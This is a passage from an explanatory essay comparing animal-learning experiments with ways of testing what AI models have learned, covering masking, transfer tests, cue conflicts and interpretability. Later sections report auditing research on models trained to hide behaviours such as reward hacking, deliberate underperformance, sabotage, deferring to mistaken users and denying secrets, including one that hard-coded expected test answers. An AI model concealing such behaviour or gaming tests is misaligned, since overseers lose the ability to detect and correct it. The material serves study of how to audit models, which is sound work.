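The same approach works on text. Suppose an assistant accepts a false claim in a prompt of 20 sentences. A developer could delete sentences at random and record how the probability of accepting the claim changes. Twenty sentences have just over a million combinations, so the developer could try them all with a small model. If the assistant was deferring to the user, the map should highlight the sentence in which the user states an opinion, even if no one had suspected that sentence.

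Longer texts have too many combinations of masked parts to test them all. SPEX, a 2025 method by Kang, Butler and colleagues, assumes that only a few combinations of words or sentences matter much, so it needs far fewer trials to search for them. It can handle texts with about a thousand parts, whereas earlier methods for finding combinations could handle only about 20. The team also applied SPEX to a model that accepts both pictures and text.

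Some misaligned features would still be hard to find by masking. If a reward model prefers long answers, deleting any sentence lowers the score a little, so no part of the map stands out. Agreement with the user depends on both the user's message and the answer, so deleting the relevant passage from either one removes it. A map could show that both passages matter without showing that the model was responding to the match between them. The controlled rewrites and the four-cell sycophancy test are more informative for these features.

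Deleting single words also leaves broken sentences, so deleting whole sentences is usually less disruptive. Replacing a sentence with a neutral one of the same length keeps the input's length constant too.

### Using a network to choose pictures for rats

A map of important regions does not show how complex the learner's strategy is. In one experiment, researchers used a convolutional network to choose pictures that would test the complexity of rats' and people's strategies.

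Twelve rats, 11 of which finished, learned to choose between two shapes on a touchscreen. The correct shape had a concave body with three balls in a level row, and the wrong one had a convex body with the balls on a slant. After training, the rats saw the shapes rotated, resized, moved and lit from different directions. They received food on a random 80 per cent of these trials, whatever they chose. Forty-five people did the same task online.

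The researchers also gave the pictures to AlexNet, an early image classifier. Its first layers respond to simple local patterns, and its later layers combine these into more complex ones. The researchers measured how well each layer's activations separated the correct shapes from the wrong ones. They then picked one set of pairs that only the early layers could separate and another set that only the later layers could separate.

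Rats were right on 64.8 per cent of the pairs that suited the early layers and 56.5 per cent of those that suited the later ones. People did better on the pairs that suited the later layers.

Rats and people differed in which of the 287 pairs of test pictures they found difficult. The correlation between their scores was 0.18, although the data were reliable enough to show a correlation of about 0.60. The rats' scores correlated with the difference in brightness between the two shapes (0.39), while people's did not (−0.12). Brightness was only part of the rats' strategy, because in training they still chose correctly more than half the time when the usual difference in brightness was absent or reversed.

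These results are good evidence that the rats used simpler features than people did, but they don't identify those features. All of AlexNet's layers together accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in the rats' scores and 25 per cent in people's. The layers that best matched the rats were towards the middle of the network, so the rats probably used something more complex than the brightness of single points.

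## New examples, balanced stimulus sets and patterns of error

A learner can do well on its training pictures by memorising each one. A map made from those pictures would then show how the learner recognises each picture, which may have little to do with the category. A *transfer test* uses examples that never appeared in training. A learner that has found a general rule should do about as well on these as before, while one that has only memorised answers should have to guess.

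The general rule may still be a shortcut, as it was for the network that sorted stars and moons by their position. Experimenters therefore also balance their stimuli so that suspected shortcuts stop working, and look for patterns in the learner's mistakes.

### Photographs of people

In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons many photographs. Pecking brought food only if the photograph had a person in it. The birds learned this and then sorted photographs they had never seen. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) treats the experiment as the start of research on how animals form categories. Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that an animal "readily forms a broad and complex concept" when its situation demands one.

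Experimenters can also check for memorisation without new pictures, by sorting the training pictures into groups at random and measuring how fast the birds learn the groups. Pusch and colleagues report that pigeons could learn such groups, but far more slowly than real categories. Real categories are presumably faster to learn because their members have something in common. A developer could make the same comparison by training a second copy of a network on shuffled labels.

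Neither check shows that the shared property is the presence of a person. D'Amato and Van Sant (1988) trained capuchin monkeys on a similar task, and the monkeys also did well on new slides. But when they misclassified a slide without people, it often contained a reddish patch, such as a slice of watermelon. The monkeys had apparently relied at least partly on a colour that often appears in pictures of people. The new pictures of people contained it too, so the overall score could not have exposed the shortcut. A direct test would use pictures of red objects without people and black-and-white pictures of people.

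### Pigeons and breast cancer

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) trained pigeons to peck one button for malignant breast tissue and another for benign tissue. In the first 15 days, the birds went from guessing to about 85 per cent correct. At each magnification, a bird trained on 24 slides and was then tested on 24 new ones. Half the birds trained on the slides that the other half were tested on, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets could not explain the test results.

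The team gave other pigeons two tasks with mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. Some birds had to find tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. Others had to tell malignant lumps from benign ones, a task that radiologists also find hard. The table gives average scores on the first day of testing.

| Task | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides in colour | 87% | 85% |
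| Calcium deposits | 83% | 69% |
| Lumps | 71% | 50% |

The four birds trained on lumps for 80 days, and one never did reliably better than guessing. When tested over the next four days, they averaged 74 per cent on the familiar images and 44 per cent on the new ones. They had apparently memorised their training examples, like the cancer-detecting dogs that had learned the smells of individual donors.

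The result for calcium deposits is harder to interpret. The birds did better than chance on new images, so they had learned something general, but they scored 14 points lower than on familiar ones. With only four birds, that difference was not statistically significant.

#### Colour and brightness

The birds' success with tissue slides ruled out pure memorisation, but the malignant slides tended to be darker and have more contrast than the benign ones. A bird could have used that difference on new slides as well as old ones. Levenson and colleagues therefore converted the slides to a single purplish hue and adjusted them by hand to even out brightness and contrast.

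Four other pigeons learned to sort the altered slides. They did better than chance on new ones, though clearly worse than the first group had done with full-colour slides. When the experimenters later began rewarding only correct choices on those new slides, the birds initially chose correctly about 74 per cent of the time.

This shows that the shape and texture of the tissue are enough to learn the task. The first group, which trained with colour, did better on new slides, which suggests that colour or brightness helped them. To find out how much, the experimenters would have had to test those birds on the altered slides.

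The birds' mistakes suggest that they judged partly by how crowded the tissue was. The benign slide they found hardest was densely packed with cells, as tumours often are, and one of the malignant slides they kept getting wrong had relatively few cells. This evidence comes from only a few slides, which the researchers examined after seeing the mistakes. A proper test would use new slides in which crowding and malignancy vary independently.

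### How many examples a learner needs

Pusch and colleagues describe Soto and Wasserman's *common elements model*, in which each picture consists of elements it shares with its category and elements unique to it. The same prediction error updates the associations of both kinds of element, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Researchers can therefore use the model to estimate when a learner will memorise individual pictures.

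Suppose a category has *N* pictures, all leading to reward and appearing equally often. Each picture has one shared element with salience *s* and one unique element with salience *u*. The shared element gains strength on every trial, while a unique element gains strength only when its own picture appears. If all strengths start at 0 and the reward supports a total of 1, the shared element ends up with a strength of

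*N* × *s* / (*N* × *s* + *u*).

A new picture contains the shared element but none of the unique elements from training, so this is also the predicted response to it.

With ten pictures, and shared and unique elements equally salient, the predicted transfer is 0.91, which is nearly complete. If the shared element is a hundredth as salient as the unique ones, the prediction falls to 0.09, and the learner would need 1,000 pictures to reach 0.91 again.

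The pigeons that memorised lumps had trained on ten malignant and ten benign examples. If the difference between malignant and benign lumps is very subtle, the formula predicts roughly this result. It also predicts that many more images would have helped, unless pigeons cannot see the difference at all.

#### Learning to match

Training-set size also matters when the intended cue is a relation between pictures. In *matching to sample*, an animal sees one picture, called the sample, and then must choose the identical picture from a pair. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes three ways to get every trial right.

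| What the animal learns | Separate facts to learn with *k* pictures | Performance on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Which side to choose for each arrangement | 2*k*(*k* − 1) | Guessing |
| Which choice goes with each sample | *k* | Guessing |
| "Choose the one that matches" | 1 | As good as before |

With two pictures there are only four arrangements, and with three there are 12. With 768 there are more than a million.

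Bodily, Katz and Wright (2008) varied the number of pictures while keeping the task the same. As Rane and colleagues recount in *Position*, the pigeons memorised when there were 24 pictures and switched to the matching rule when there were up to 768. Pusch and colleagues describe a similar result from 1988, in which pigeons transferred to new pictures after training with 232 pictures but not with a much smaller set.

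Memorisation is possible even with a large training set. A bird trained on 768 pictures could learn one choice for each sample, and Levenson and colleagues mention that pigeons can recall more than 1,800 images. Chimpanzees in a 1967 experiment by Farrer got more than 90 per cent of their matching trials right, but control tests showed that they had learned 17 separate answers. Only a test with new pictures can show whether an animal has memorised its answers.

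A large set is not always necessary, either. Colombo and Scarf describe pigeons that transferred very well after training with just three pictures. These birds had to peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, which probably made them treat it as something to compare. Another group that had to peck just as often, but trained with two pictures, did not transfer. The kind of picture also mattered. Pigeons trained with three shapes transferred to a new shape and a new colour, but pigeons trained with two shapes and a colour did not transfer to two new shapes.

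The test pictures also have to be new from the animal's point of view. In one early experiment, pigeons trained with red and green did well with yellow and blue. But pigeons treat yellow as similar to red, and blue as similar to green, so the birds may have been reusing answers they had already learned. This problem is harder with language models, because their training data are so large that a tester can seldom be sure a question is new. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell warns that a model can also piece together an answer from similar questions in its training data.

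#### A rule against a resemblance

Even perfect transfer may not mean that a pigeon has learned to match. Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015), in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, point out that in the experiments by Bodily and colleagues, the sample always came first, so a bird could have chosen whichever picture it had seen most recently. That strategy works for any picture, so a transfer test cannot distinguish it from matching.

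Maes and colleagues used a design by Shanks and Darby in which following a rule and relying on resemblance lead to opposite responses. In training, A and B each bring a reward alone but not together, while C and D bring one only together. The rule is that a pair has the opposite outcome to its members. The learner also trains on parts of other problems and is then tested on the missing parts.

| Training | Test | Response by resemblance | Response by the rule |
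|---|---|---|---|
| I rewarded, J rewarded | I and J together | Expect reward | Expect nothing |
| K and L together, not rewarded | K alone | Expect nothing | Expect reward |

Shanks and Darby found that people who had done well in training mostly followed the rule, while people who had done less well relied on resemblance. Maes and colleagues found that rats and pigeons relied on resemblance even though they had learned the training problems. Both studies used a cue-conflict test for rules, which is more informative than a transfer test on which rule and resemblance lead to the same answer.

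### Making number the only reliable cue

Balancing a set of stimuli is hard because removing one shortcut can create another. Suppose an experimenter wants a monkey to choose the picture with more dots. If all the dots are the same size, the picture with more dots also has more black area. The experimenter can shrink the dots to keep the total black area the same, but then the picture with more dots always has smaller dots.

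Using equal numbers of both kinds of picture would reveal whether a monkey relied on only one of these cues. A monkey that followed total area would always be right when the dots were the same size and would have to guess when the areas were equal, so it would average 75 per cent correct. But a monkey that chose the larger black area, and the smaller dots whenever the areas were equal, would be right on every trial without using number.

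Brannon and Terrace (2000) therefore also used pictures in which the size of the items varied almost at random, so that neither area nor item size reliably indicated number. Rane and colleagues count seven kinds of stimulus set in the experiment, each designed to rule out a way of succeeding without using number. Monkeys that had learned to touch pictures of one to four items in ascending order could then order pairs of larger numbers, from five to nine.

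Test sets for reward models need similar care. A developer might make the better answer the longer one in exactly half the pairs, so that a model that always prefers long answers scores 50 per cent. But if the longer answers are better on factual questions and the shorter ones are better on requests for advice, a model could still get every pair right from length and topic. To prevent this, the developer has to balance length within each topic, because balancing each cue separately is not enough.

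### Characteristic errors

Experimenters can balance or remove a cue only if they already suspect that it matters. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor and colleagues, 2022) recommends paying more attention to errors, biases and limits. Many processes can produce a correct answer, so success alone does little to distinguish them. They often fail in different ways, however, so a characteristic pattern of errors can serve as a *signature* of one process.

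In *transitive inference*, for example, an animal learns that A beats B, B beats C, and so on down to G, then chooses between two items it has never seen together, such as B and F. Suppose one learner gives each item a position on a line and compares positions, with some random error. Another works along the chain one step at a time, with a small chance of a mistake at each step. The invented figures below assume that each place of separation adds 0.5 to the first learner's log-odds of a correct answer, and that the second learner gets each step right 95 per cent of the time.

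| Places apart | Compares positions | Works step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 95% |
| 2 | 73% | 90% |
| 4 | 88% | 81% |

Both learners score above chance on pairs they have never seen, but the first gets more accurate as the items get further apart, while the second gets less accurate. People, monkeys and pigeons show the first pattern, which psychologists call the *symbolic distance effect*.

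The choice of test pairs also matters. A was always the right choice in training and G always the wrong one, so a learner can get any pair that includes either of them right without inferring anything. B and F are a better test, since each has been both a right and a wrong choice. But B may still have been rewarded more often than F when chosen, for example because an animal that has learned to choose A over B rarely chooses B when it is wrong.

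Some pigeons that appear to make the inference do seem to rely on such records, while others do not. According to *relational learning*, a web page from a Drake University laboratory, Kandray, Acerbo and Lazareva (2015) found that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impaired only the pigeons that did not rely on the records.

#### GPT-4o

Rane and colleagues gave transitive inference problems to GPT-4o, gradually removing the verbal help. At first they told the model which items were bigger and asked about pairs they had not mentioned. In the last task, they used seven unrelated words and never mentioned an order. The model chose between neighbouring words and learned from feedback which was correct. It then had to choose between words that had never appeared together. The version of *Position* submitted to the conference gives these scores:

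| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple question about A and C | 100% |
| Animal names, in true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animal names, in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Unrelated words, with feedback only | 40% |

The reversed animal names are a cue-conflict test, because the prompt contradicts what the model learned about animals in training. The drop from 92 to 78 per cent suggests that this earlier learning influenced some of its answers. GPT-4o also showed the symbolic distance effect on the tasks with a stated order.

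The 40 per cent score in the last task is close to chance. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models have since replaced it, so the score is weak evidence of what current models can do. Whether the model made a mistake is also debatable, because B can beat C and C can beat D without B beating D, as in rock, paper, scissors. The model was not told that the words formed an order, so the test measured whether it would assume one.

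#### When networks infer an order

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that whether this assumption holds depends on how a network learns. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on seven pictures with a hidden order. Some networks saw the same order throughout training and stored it in their weights. Others got a new order in every sequence, along with the correct answers for neighbouring pictures, and had to answer a question about one of those pairs.

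Both kinds of network learned the neighbouring pairs. The networks that stored the order also got more distant pairs right and showed the symbolic distance effect. The networks that worked from a list looked up the matching pair and copied its answer. On distant pairs, they did better than chance only when one of the pictures was first or last in the order. This may help explain why GPT-4o failed when it had to learn the pairs within a conversation.

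The networks that worked from a list could learn to make the inference if their training included distant pairs, but they did not show the distance effect. Judged by accuracy alone, they would have looked much like the networks that stored the order. Training them on an unrelated task that involved fitting straight lines led them to both make the inference and show the effect. Geerts and colleagues also told seven language models to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle, and six did better with the line.

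Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, went further and predicted specific mistakes. In one of their tasks, nine sports teams formed an order in which each team beat the next, except that team 6 also beat team 4. For a pair that the learner has not seen, their theory predicts

answer = rank(first team) − rank(second team),

where a positive answer means that the first team wins. To accommodate the exception, the learner lowers the ranks of the teams before the loop and raises the ranks of those after it. The most vulnerable comparison is therefore between team 3 and team 7. If training strongly discourages large changes to the weights, the learner should end up predicting that team 7 wins.

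Cheng and Lippl then trained small language models on such results. In Qwen3.5-4B, they trained only the last layer and penalised changes to its weights. As they increased the penalty, accuracy on teams 3 and 7 eventually fell below the chance level of 50 per cent. Accuracy on pairs within the same part of the order also fell, but not below chance. A score well below chance is more informative than one at chance, because it shows that the model is following a rule that gives the wrong answer.

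### Correct answers from unintended rules

Language models can also state the rule they used, which gives researchers another kind of evidence. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for such rules on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

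The models were given each grid as a table of numbers, with one number for each colour. OpenAI's o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right when it could run Python programs, slightly more than the 73 per cent that people got right from pictures. The researchers then judged whether each stated rule was the one the puzzle's designers had intended. About 27 per cent of the correct grids from o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 per cent for people.

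In one puzzle, the intended rule was to keep only the colour in the middle. Claude instead looked for the least common values, sorted them and returned the second smallest. This happened to give the right grid, but it depended on the colours' code numbers, which were meant to be arbitrary. A tester could expose such a rule by renumbering the colours, which would often change Claude's answer but not the intended one. Preliminary experiments by the same researchers suggest that models depend on the usual colour codes in the original ARC puzzles too.

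The gap between models and people is less certain than the percentages suggest. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended, the total for people would be 26 per cent, almost the same as for o3. That is unlikely, and the wording of the rules also suggests a real difference, since people mentioned objects and shapes more often than the models, which more often mentioned cells, rows and values. But people saw colours and the models received numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given numbers would use the same shortcuts.

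A model might also state one rule and reach its answer some other way. The grid agreed with the stated rule in more than 90 per cent of the cases that the researchers checked, which makes the rules useful evidence but doesn't prove that the model used them. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, only a little over half of the rules fell into the same class every time.

Low scores can also be misleading. When o3 worked from pictures, it got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right but gave the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles, so it often found the rule but failed to draw the answer.

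#### Using the same rule in five ways

That study is one of two by Mitchell's group accepted for the 2026 NeurIPS conference. In the other, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave newer models five further tests of each rule in 400 of the original ARC puzzles. The model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five examples follows it;
- make up a new example;
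- repair a faulty example;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The five models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five further tests on 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 per cent. The models also ranked differently when they had to pass all five tests. MiniMax M2.5 solved more of the ordinary puzzles than Kimi K2.5 (72.9 against 63.4 per cent), but Kimi passed all five tests on more of them (38.6 against 20.6 per cent).

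Part of the drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time if the tests were independent. To allow for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and compared running five different tests once each with running a single test five times. The five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, and the repeated test in 20.2 per cent. Without the task of making new examples, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent, so the evidence that running different tests exposes more failures than repeating one is weak.

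The very low scores on new puzzles also lack a human comparison. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three team members could solve it in the ordinary way, but they did not measure how often people would pass all five tests.

Models sometimes wrote a correct program for a puzzle but then answered another test on the same original puzzle incorrectly. A tester who sees a model state a rule correctly therefore cannot assume that the model will follow it elsewhere. In these cases, the program and the answer agreed only 21.1 per cent of the time. This figure is less informative because it largely follows from the definitions, since a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer.

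A test's results depend heavily on which wrong answers it includes. On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47 and 71 per cent of the faulty examples made by people, but no more than 23 per cent of those made by damaging a program that carried out the rule. People's mistakes usually come from a rule close to the right one, so they are harder to reject. A developer testing whether a model has learned honesty, for example, should include misleading but literally true answers as well as plain lies.

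### Alignment training and separate audits

Developers can also train a model on cases so similar to a safety test that a better score means little. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, compared several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. One test placed the model in fictional dilemmas where it might misbehave. Training on similar cases raised the model's score on this test but did not improve the results of separate audits.

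Other training carried over better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one yourself. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, and so did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

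The audits tested these models much as new images had tested the pigeons. They showed that the improvement from training on similar cases was narrow, but not what the models had learned instead. A model might have memorised particular responses, or learned to behave well whenever a prompt resembled the test. The formula for shared and unique elements may explain this. Cases modelled on one test share a format, a setting and a kind of temptation, which may all be easier to learn than the principle behind the right answer.

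A developer could distinguish these possibilities by changing one part of the dilemma at a time. If the model misbehaves when the same temptation appears in a new setting, its good behaviour probably depends on the old setting. If it refuses a harmless request because the setting resembles the test, it is using the setting as a cue.

An audit works as a transfer test only until developers train on it. The same limit applied to the compressed images shown to Levenson's pigeons. When any choice on a heavily compressed copy brought food, the birds scored 73 per cent on the copies, compared with 94 per cent on the original single-hue slides. After 15 days in which only correct choices brought food, their score on the copies rose to 90 per cent. The birds could therefore learn to sort compressed images, but the experimenters could no longer use those images to measure how well the original training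 carried over.

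## Behavioural tests compared with interpretability

An experimenter usually has to infer what a pigeon has learned by observing what it pecks. A developer can observe a network's answers and also record every number it computes between its input and its answer. *Interpretability* methods use these numbers to explain the network's behaviour. Most of these methods use *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

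### What the internal methods measure

*Attribution maps*, such as the heatmaps that led Lapuschkin's group to the copyright tag, show which parts of an input contributed to an answer. A simple version uses the *gradient*, which measures how much the score for an answer would change if one pixel became slightly brighter.

A *linear probe* tests whether a property can be read from the activations. Researchers record the activations for, say, true and false statements, and train a classifier of the form

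score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

where the *h*s are activations and training sets the *w*s and *b*. A positive score means "true". If the probe does well on new statements, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this does not show whether the model's decisions depend on the information.

A *sparse autoencoder* can suggest features that nobody has thought to label. Language models seem to represent more features than they have activations in a layer, so each activation takes part in many features. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and approximates the activations as

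*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

with nearly all the strengths *f* equal to zero. A person or another model then labels each direction by looking for what its strongest examples have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that a label may predict well when a direction is active and yet describe something that is only correlated with the real feature.

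Some tools turn activations into words. The *logit lens* converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. A *natural language autoencoder* uses one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful rebuild shows only that the description identifies the activation, and that the description could still be wrong about what the activation does.

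In an *intervention*, a researcher changes the activations and records whether the output changes. The researcher can delete a feature by subtracting its contribution, *f* × *d*, or add it where it was absent, which is called *steering*. The equivalent behavioural tests change the input instead, by erasing a copyright tag or pasting one in.

Šekrst and Geld describe a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the Texas feature did, the replacement would probably have failed.

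### Planted cues in pictures

Judging an internal method requires a model whose cue is already known. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one category.

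The researchers used a behavioural test to check that each model had learned the planted cue. They took pictures that the model had put in other categories, added the cue and counted how often the model switched to the category paired with the cue. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10 per cent for every cue. They then judged the internal methods against these results.

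Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag for models that relied on it, but they often did so for normal models too. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, gradient maps scored 0.71 with the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 with the model that ignored it. A tester who saw only these maps could not have told which model used the tag. The maps also did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

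A heatmap can highlight a tag only in pictures that contain it, so a tester who doesn't suspect the tag may miss it by looking only at pictures without it. Lapuschkin's group did find an unsuspected tag with heatmaps, but about a fifth of their horse pictures contained it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compared explanations from models with and without a spurious cue, and reached a more optimistic conclusion about whether some methods could detect an unknown cue. But it is easier to see that two models' explanations differ than to work out which cue is responsible, and a developer seldom has a model without the cue for comparison.

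Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about spurious cues, the median rating of the model that relied on them was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. This is a small improvement, and one kind of explanation also lowered the normal model's rating from 4 to 3.

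Among people who had been warned, only those using *concept activation* clearly rejected the spurious model, with a median rating of 2. With this method, the user names a concept and measures how much it affects a category, so someone must suspect the cue first, as with a removal test.

### Contests to find a hidden behaviour

Researchers now also plant behaviours in language models and ask auditors to find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found a model's hidden reward-hacking objective in a 2025 contest run by Marks and colleagues. In another 2025 contest, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify which were deliberately underperforming.

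People can audit a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an automated auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

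| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many answers begun for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last tool in the table uses activations. Whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models. They planted some behaviours with documents describing them and others with sample conversations, and they used two methods to train the models not to confess. For models trained with the documents and the weaker method, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. For models trained with the stronger method, the tools lowered it by about 4 percentage points, whether the behaviours were planted with documents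 or conversations.

One of the 14 behaviours was deferring to mistaken users. The auditor identified it in 17 of 64 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read conversations from a separate testing program. A four-cell sycophancy test would probably have found it more often, but the auditor had to come up with that test itself.

The auditor also missed clues from the interpretability tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the tests' expected answers. Some of the active features in a sparse autoencoder were related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same evidence.

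*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models that acted on a secret, such as the user's gender, but denied knowing it. Beginning the model's answer with words like "My secret is" worked best for revealing the secret. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped consistently, but less.

Auditors have also done well when they did not have to overcome concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide what they were doing, and did not flag two harmless ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations at once.

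The best behavioural tools in these contests mostly work by getting a model to produce text that reveals what its training contained. This is quite different from an animal-style conflict test, which changes a cue and records the choice, so the tools' success is only indirect evidence in favour of animal-style tests.

#### When the model's explanation is missing or false

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated the information in a model's words from the information its internals add. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation.

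An automated auditor received ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then predicted the model's decisions on new cases. The table gives its accuracy.

| Evidence added to the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
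| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

*Relevance patching* is another way to estimate how much each fact contributes to the decision. It helped slightly, whether or not the model's explanations were honest.

The behavioural evidence in this experiment was weaker than it needed to be because the ten cases were chosen at random. A tester who chose the cases could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changed. As a next step, Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the auditor choose its cases.

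### Does planting a behaviour make it easier to find?

Results from planted behaviours may not hold for behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, in small language models. They used several training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

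The models still differed greatly in how easily internal tools could expose the habit. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1 per cent of the time on average for models trained directly on the habit, but only 16.3 per cent for models that learned it from another trained model's answers. The figure was 10.8 per cent when the researchers worked the habit into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real habit might arise.

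The strongest results generally came from comparing the activations of a model that has a habit with those of a version that lacks it. A developer looking for an unknown habit may not have such a version.

Planting a habit in a model can also make an interpretability tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some training methods damaged a model's general abilities, and that the logit lens revealed less in the damaged models. Across 19 of the models with harmless habits, the lens's success correlated with scores on a general-knowledge test at 0.76. Benchmarks therefore need models trained by several methods and a check on what else the training changed.

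### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied only behaviours that had not been planted. Their program takes many prompts, mostly from real users, collects 30 answers to each, and looks for anything unexpected. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining some code and gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's two parameters were called "max" and "min". With the names "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 answers. "Multiplier" and "offset" did not cause the error either, but "upper" and "lower" did, which helped to rule out the possibility that any change of name would prevent it. The model was apparently relying on names that suggested a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

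Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools could help predict such results. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would greatly change how often the behaviour occurred. Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles did not improve its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but seldom connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output described the feature and the behaviour as causally linked in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

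This is good evidence that these tools added little to a careful reading of the conversation. It doesn't show that internal methods in general are useless, because the researchers did not allow interventions. Editing the prompt measured the effect directly, and a complete investigation cost only about one or two dollars.

### Features a model represents but does not use

Suppose a model computes two numbers for each claim it reads. The number *t* is 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, and *u* is 1 if the user believes it and −1 if the user doubts it. The model accepts the claim exactly when *u* is 1, so deleting *t* would not change any of its answers, even though a probe for truth would be right every time. Similarly, the pigeons had learned about shape, but their pecking depended almost entirely on colour.

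A successful probe may not show that the model learned the property in training. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from enough nonlinear features, even random ones. Training the same probe on a network with random weights is therefore a useful control.

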